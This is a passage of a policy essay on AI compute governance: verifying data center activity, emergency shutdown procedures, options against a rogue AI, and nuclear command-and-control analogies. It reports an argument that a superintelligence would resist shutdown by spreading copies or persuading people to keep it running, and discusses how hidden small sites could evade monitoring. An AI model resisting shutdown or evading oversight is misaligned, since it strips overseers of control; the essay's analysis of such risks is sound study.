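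Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of jobs are prohibited training and the program classifies 95 percent of both permitted and prohibited jobs correctly. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 permitted jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be real. An alarm based on telemetry is therefore a better reason to inspect a site than to shut it down. Researchers have also not systematically tested the method against owners who try to evade detection.

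MIRI's summary describes two further checks for rivals who do not trust each other:

- **Records of network traffic.** A device whose design both sides know makes a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data center and stores it elsewhere. Auditors can later ask the owner to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match. They do not need to read the data.
- **Repeated calculations.** The auditors run some of the declared work on their own computers. One of the papers showed that they can reproduce a model's answers exactly if they know enough about the original hardware and software. An exact match leaves less room to hide other work than an approximate one.

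These methods suit a campus or several large sites run by one company. They would be expensive to install at thousands of small sites and nearly useless against a drone with no connection.

Companies can also give outsiders access before a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to host independent evaluators, who would check safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Such evaluators could reveal more than any satellite, but companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

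Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and controlling known sites to remain feasible as thresholds fall, while finding hidden sites becomes much harder. This implies that chips should be registered while most of them are still in large, visible data centers. Their analysis leaves out law, cost and politics, which could block a treaty long before technical limits do.

### Ordering an emergency shutdown

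On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also calls for outside oversight and for companies to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models. These proposals are not law. Earlier California bills included a "kill switch" and outside audits, but SB 53 left them out, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

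California would have to act mainly through the companies, because none of the five largest American sites is in the state. A developer that rents computing capacity may need several cloud companies to help carry out a shutdown order. A useful procedure would list every site that runs the model and who can shut down each one, including its backup generators. It would also cover copies of the weights, so that nobody restarts the model by mistake. Practicing on one site at a time would show whether the staff could follow the procedure.

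If an uncontrolled AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be much worse. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States might attempt on its own and at short notice.

The first was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimated that about 150 explosions would be needed to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows could weaken the pulse tenfold, so computers inside might survive. The attack could also cripple the power grid that people would need for their response, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war.

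Shutting down the global internet would also cause enormous harm, and a complete shutdown is unlikely because the network has many independent routes. The third option, specialized AI that hunts the uncontrolled system, is speculative and could itself escape control. Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning for it.

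The study deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. Those measures cause far less harm, but they work only if officials know where the AI is running and can reach every important site. A government therefore has much better options against an AI system that needs large clusters than against one that can run on ordinary devices.

### Dispersal as a limit on power

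The ability to switch off AI can itself be dangerous. A company or government that alone controlled the most capable systems could deny them to its opponents or use them to dominate everyone else. Kryś and colleagues report that supporters of decentralized AI see collectively owned models as a defense against this. Decentralized networks could also train on private data that people do not want to give to a technology company, because the data could stay with its owners.

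They recommend comparing the additional risks of decentralization with its benefits, but do not decide whether it is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind the leading ones and defenses improve. Those conditions are reasonable for today's volunteer projects, but a government would have to keep checking them, because a network without an off switch would be hard to shut down after its models caught up.

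Concentration of power depends on who owns the chips and models, so spreading out the buildings does not necessarily reduce it. If Microsoft divided one campus among 20 sites, the same executives would control all of them. Distributed training could also strengthen the largest companies by helping them get more electricity. If several independent companies or public institutions each owned large, registered sites, none of them would control all advanced AI, and inspectors would still have sites to visit and courts would have operators to hold responsible.

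## Would competition push AI beyond control?

A government can inspect and close large, registered data centers, so much depends on whether builders keep choosing them. A pessimist could argue that competition will push builders toward designs that outsiders cannot inspect or stop. The argument has five premises:

1. People who build AI data centers expect attack.
2. That expectation changes what they build.
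3. The changes they choose reduce outside control.
4. Rivals copy the changes, because restraint looks like weakness.
5. Nothing strong enough pushes back.

The conclusion needs all five, and a premise can be true in one country and false in another.

### Who expects an attack

Builders in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have good reason to expect attack. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to The Straits Times. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Stronger countries may also have reason to worry. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months in AI could give one country so large an advantage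 that a rival would attack its AI infrastructure.

The best objection is that most of the largest sites are in the United States, whose main rival in AI is China, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, and that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

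A builder can prepare for an attack without thinking it likely. In the earlier example of a $30 billion campus, a 15 percent chance of a heavy attack was enough to justify spending 10 percent more on dispersal. A builder in Abu Dhabi could easily believe the risk is that high. American developers have said little in public to suggest that they see that much risk, and it is harder to know what Chinese planners expect.

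### War or a shortage of electricity

A developer that expects attack may build several sites instead of one, but so may a developer that cannot get enough power in one place. A dispersed layout is therefore weak evidence of fear. Probability theory gives a way to compare such signs:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the builder fears attack ÷ chance of the sign if it does not).

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that fear of attack shaped a plan, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 90 percent of builders who fear attack would use several sites, and 60 percent of other builders would too, then seeing several sites raises the chance only to about 27 percent. Missile interceptors are much stronger evidence. If half the fearful builders would install them but only 1 percent of the others would, seeing interceptors raises the chance from 20 to about 93 percent. These numbers are invented,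 but they show why some features of a site reveal more about its owner's motives than others:

| Feature | Would a power shortage explain it? | Would fear of attack explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several large sites | Yes | Yes |
| Generators on site | Yes | Yes |
| A location beside a gas plant with spare capacity | Yes | No |
| Spare computing capacity far away | No, but ordinary breakdowns might | Yes |
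| Burial, nets or interceptors | No | Yes |

The Gulf plans are more revealing, and some people there have explained their reasons. Eric Leandri, the chief executive of the Emirati AI company Aleria, said his company first considered building one center. "Now we have to distribute it, especially for security reasons," he said in Essaid (2026), *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*. Leandri sells AI systems that customers run within their own country, so he benefits when they worry about security. His statement is still among the clearest public evidence that war changed a layout, and the interceptors and mountain sites in the Emirati redesign support it.

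American officials give different reasons. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that declared data centers critical national security infrastructure, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. But the order told agencies to issue permits faster, not to protect the buildings. The Army's offer of land on its bases is mainly about electricity. American officials usually treat AI as a security matter because they want more of it than China has, and that goal favors whatever design is quickest to build.

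China's main siting policy is "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national program launched in 2022 to move computing to inland regions with cheap land and renewable electricity. Horinger is one of its designated clusters. Inland sites would also be farther from a war over Taiwan, but the government's stated reasons were energy and regional development. At least one data center is an exception. The internet company Tencent opened it in 2018 in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province, and Chinese descriptions stressed how well hidden and protected it was, though it was meant for backup storage, not for training advanced models.

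Even in the Gulf, the Saudi company Humain is still planning more than six gigawatts of data center capacity, the Washington Post reports. But a builder can keep its growth plans and still change the design. A company that sells blast-proof panels told the newspaper that walls and server protection add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center, which a Gulf government can afford.

A private company may prefer to build outside the Emirates. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months there, compared with two years in the United States, according to Just Security. It estimates that returns in the Emirates are likely to fall below those in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year.

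A company that leaves the Gulf for fear of attack would probably build another ordinary, visible campus in a place such as Texas. AI would then become more concentrated and easier for the American government to oversee. A government that insists on having AI on its own territory cannot move its data centers abroad, so the pressure to bury and disperse them falls mainly on governments such as the UAE's.

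### What outsiders would lose

Whether a design reduces "outside control" depends on who the outsider is. Builders are now considering burying facilities, adding air defenses and using several large sites under one owner. These changes would greatly reduce a hostile air force's control but would only slightly reduce a domestic regulator's.

To escape a domestic regulator as well, an owner would have to use much smaller sites. It could divide a 1-gigawatt campus into 125 sites of 8 megawatts, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. The owner would need 125 power connections and at least 625 guards, assuming five people for each guard post. It would also have to hide its chip purchases and keep all its staff quiet. Few owners would accept this for a small gain in safety, though a country that kept losing its large sites might.

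War could also weaken control over AI without any change to the buildings. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes three ways smaller wars could do this. Time pressure could lead an army to use an AI system before it is safe. A state that has lost officials and officers could give their work to AI. Failures could also be harder to notice and stop when many AI systems and people interact in a war.

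Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study. They assume the warring parties can get highly capable AI. The danger would be smaller if AI advised human decision-makers instead of replacing them. Drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts their radio link are an early sign of the same pressure, although their software is simple.

Competition can also lead a government to give up oversight it already has. On July 14, 2026, the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the Emirates. This ended the earlier licenses, which had imposed security and reporting conditions and limited China's remote access to Emirati data centers. Just Security warns that the United States now has less insight and legal authority to protect model weights there. The new rule probably reduced American oversight more than burying the same data centers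 would.

### Shelters and hiding places

The claim that rivals would copy one another's protection rests on the security dilemma, in which one country protects itself, its neighbor takes this as preparation for attack and responds, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and other countries cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

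AI data centers come close to meeting both conditions. A cheap drone can disable one, and the same chips can serve hospitals or train a model for designing weapons. Burying the chips makes them harder to attack, which should reassure their owner. But it also makes it harder for a rival to see what the owner is doing, which may make the rival more nervous.

Rendall and colleagues warn that because a rival's progress in AI is hard to judge, both sides in a crisis could expect to win a war. Prestige also pushes countries to compete. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), countries face strong disapproval for developing chemical weapons but gain prestige from leading in AI, so restraint on AI looks like weakness instead of responsibility.

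Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow shows why a rival struggles to tell whether a site was buried for protection or concealment. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in a letter on September 21, 2009, that it was building the plant, four days before Western leaders revealed it. In the letter, Iran claimed a right to protect nuclear sites with "passive defense systems" (IAEA, 2009). In an October letter quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), Iran said that other countries had threatened targets including its main enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran called Fordow a "contingency enrichment plant" that would keep working after an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

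Fordow could have been meant both to protect uranium enrichment from attack and to hide it from inspectors. The threat of attack was real, since the United States bombed Fordow and Natanz in 2025. But Iran had started building Fordow about two years before it told the inspectors, and they still wanted to know what the plant was for and when Iran had designed it. Two outside analysts compared its planned capacity with Iran's explanation. They concluded that the plant was too small to be a useful replacement for Natanz and that Iran probably had other sites like it, as one of them recalls in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*.

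The size of an underground AI data center would reveal even less about its purpose. Rivals also have reason to fear that they have missed some sites entirely. By the end of the 1991 Gulf War, American planners had identified only 8 of the 21 Iraqi nuclear facilities that United Nations inspectors found in the following month.

Still, there is little evidence that countries are copying one another's AI shelters. The Emirates and Russia were reacting to attacks, not to a rival's shelters. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

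Countries are therefore most likely to copy measures that are cheap or have an obvious military use, such as nets and drone guidance. A country short of chips has less reason to copy a costly network of hidden sites, because hiding its chips would not give it more computing capacity. But suspicion alone could still create a security dilemma. If American intelligence saw China digging large halls for AI chips, officials might call for American ones before knowing why China was building them.

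### How governments kept command of nuclear weapons

The most obvious force against uncontrollable AI is that governments want to command their own systems. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because the superpowers also had to protect them from attack without losing control of them. Arceneaux writes in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) that the most direct theories of how states do this still come from the political scientists Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan's work in the early 1990s.

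Feaver described an "always/never dilemma" in which nuclear weapons must always work when a leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, but must never go off by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers add, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, that civilians must also keep unusually tight control of the weapons. Measures that serve one of these aims often harm another.

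American leaders feared that a Soviet attack could kill the president or cut communications before anyone gave an order. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower therefore authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions if there was no time to reach him. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times until the 1970s. Feaver and Geers explain that delegating authority was appealing because communications that could survive every possible attack would be extremely expensive, while written instructions cost almost nothing.

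Dispersing nuclear weapons made it harder to prevent their unauthorized use. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US Air Force moved 161 nuclear-armed fighters to 16 other airfields so that one attack could not destroy them all. *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) describes how, three days later, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin, one of the dispersal airfields, the alarm that sounded there was the signal for the nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his headlights to stop them.

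Electronic locks restored some of the control that dispersal had weakened. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A soldier or thief could not set off a locked weapon without the right code. But a commander with authority to act when communications fail must also have the code, so the lock offers no protection against that commander. Some forces rejected locks. British missile submarines have none, and each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the crew what to do if contact with the government is lost.

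Fear of attack could lead the owner of an AI system to make similar choices. An owner who expects to lose contact with a data center could program it to keep working without further orders, which would be the cheapest way to survive a broken connection. That is harmless if the site processes card payments, but much more dangerous if its AI directs weapons or carries out its own research.

The owner could instead protect the connection. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) links vulnerable command networks to the risky steps nuclear states may take in a crisis to protect their weapons. By the same reasoning, spare cables and protected control rooms would make an AI data center safer, because the owner would have less reason to let the AI act without orders.

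The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the view that states keep control of dangerous technology while they compete. The United States added locks to its nuclear weapons during an arms race, and in 1976 it reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the authority it had given commanders to use them. But for roughly two decades, it accepted looser control because it feared a surprise attack.

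### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A lock on a data center gives less control than a lock on a nuclear weapon, because model weights, unlike the weapon, can be copied. The lock does not control a stolen copy, although the thief still needs chips to run it.

Nuclear weapons also do nothing until someone uses them, whereas an AI system may take thousands of actions a day. Its owner cannot require an order for each one, and has to decide which actions need permission. Feaver and Geers noticed a similar difference with cyber weapons. The United States has prepared for nuclear war since 1945 without fighting one, but it is under some form of cyberattack almost all the time, so they do not expect the always/never dilemma to apply to cyber weapons in the same way.

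Nuclear locks protect weapons from people, but an advanced AI might try to get around its own controls. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it couldn't achieve almost any goal if it were switched off. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. This argument is about systems far more capable than people, and nuclear history has no comparable case.

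Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments owned from the start, most advanced AI belongs to private companies. In a serious conflict, a government could take over the companies' chips and models, especially if an attack had destroyed part of the country's capacity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) expects competition between countries to bring closer state involvement and tighter controls on the most advanced models, but it also expects mistrust to block credible verification between rivals. A government could therefore gain more control over its own AI while other countries lose the ability to check what that AI is doing.

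### Theft, cost and inspections

The fear of theft also discourages owners from using many small sites. If each site had a 2 percent chance of theft per year, the invented figure used earlier, 125 sites would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one theft per year. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would not accept that risk, and neither would a government that wanted to keep the model from its enemies. This restraint disappears if the weights are already public or an enemy has stolen them.

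Large open sites are also cheaper and quicker to build, so competition for speed favors them over the designs that are hardest to control. That advantage reverses once an enemy destroys large sites faster than their owner can replace them.

Before that happens, rivals could agree to inspections in exchange for a promise not to attack. If inspections lowered the chance of losing a $30 billion campus by 5 percentage points, they would be worth about $1.5 billion to the owner, not counting lost revenue. In return, the rival would learn whether an underground hall contained what its owner had declared. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends that countries agree on rules for attacking AI infrastructure, and such rules could protect inspected sites.

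The main difficulty is that inspectors might learn valuable secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to AI chips that would check whether the owner was following an agreed rule, without revealing anything else about the work. A tamper-resistant enclosure would have to protect the device even from a determined government. The device could also enforce the rule automatically, but buyers would then worry about hidden switches, as China did with Nvidia's chips. Rivals would probably find it easier to accept a device that only reports violations.

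*The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", because people can copy weights instantly and train models in secret. That is too pessimistic about large training runs, but closer to the truth about small ones and copies of a finished model.

Rivals would have to agree on inspections before a war. Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow under a 2015 agreement that gave inspectors regular access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the following year. After the United States bombed the site in 2025, Iran kept the inspectors out.
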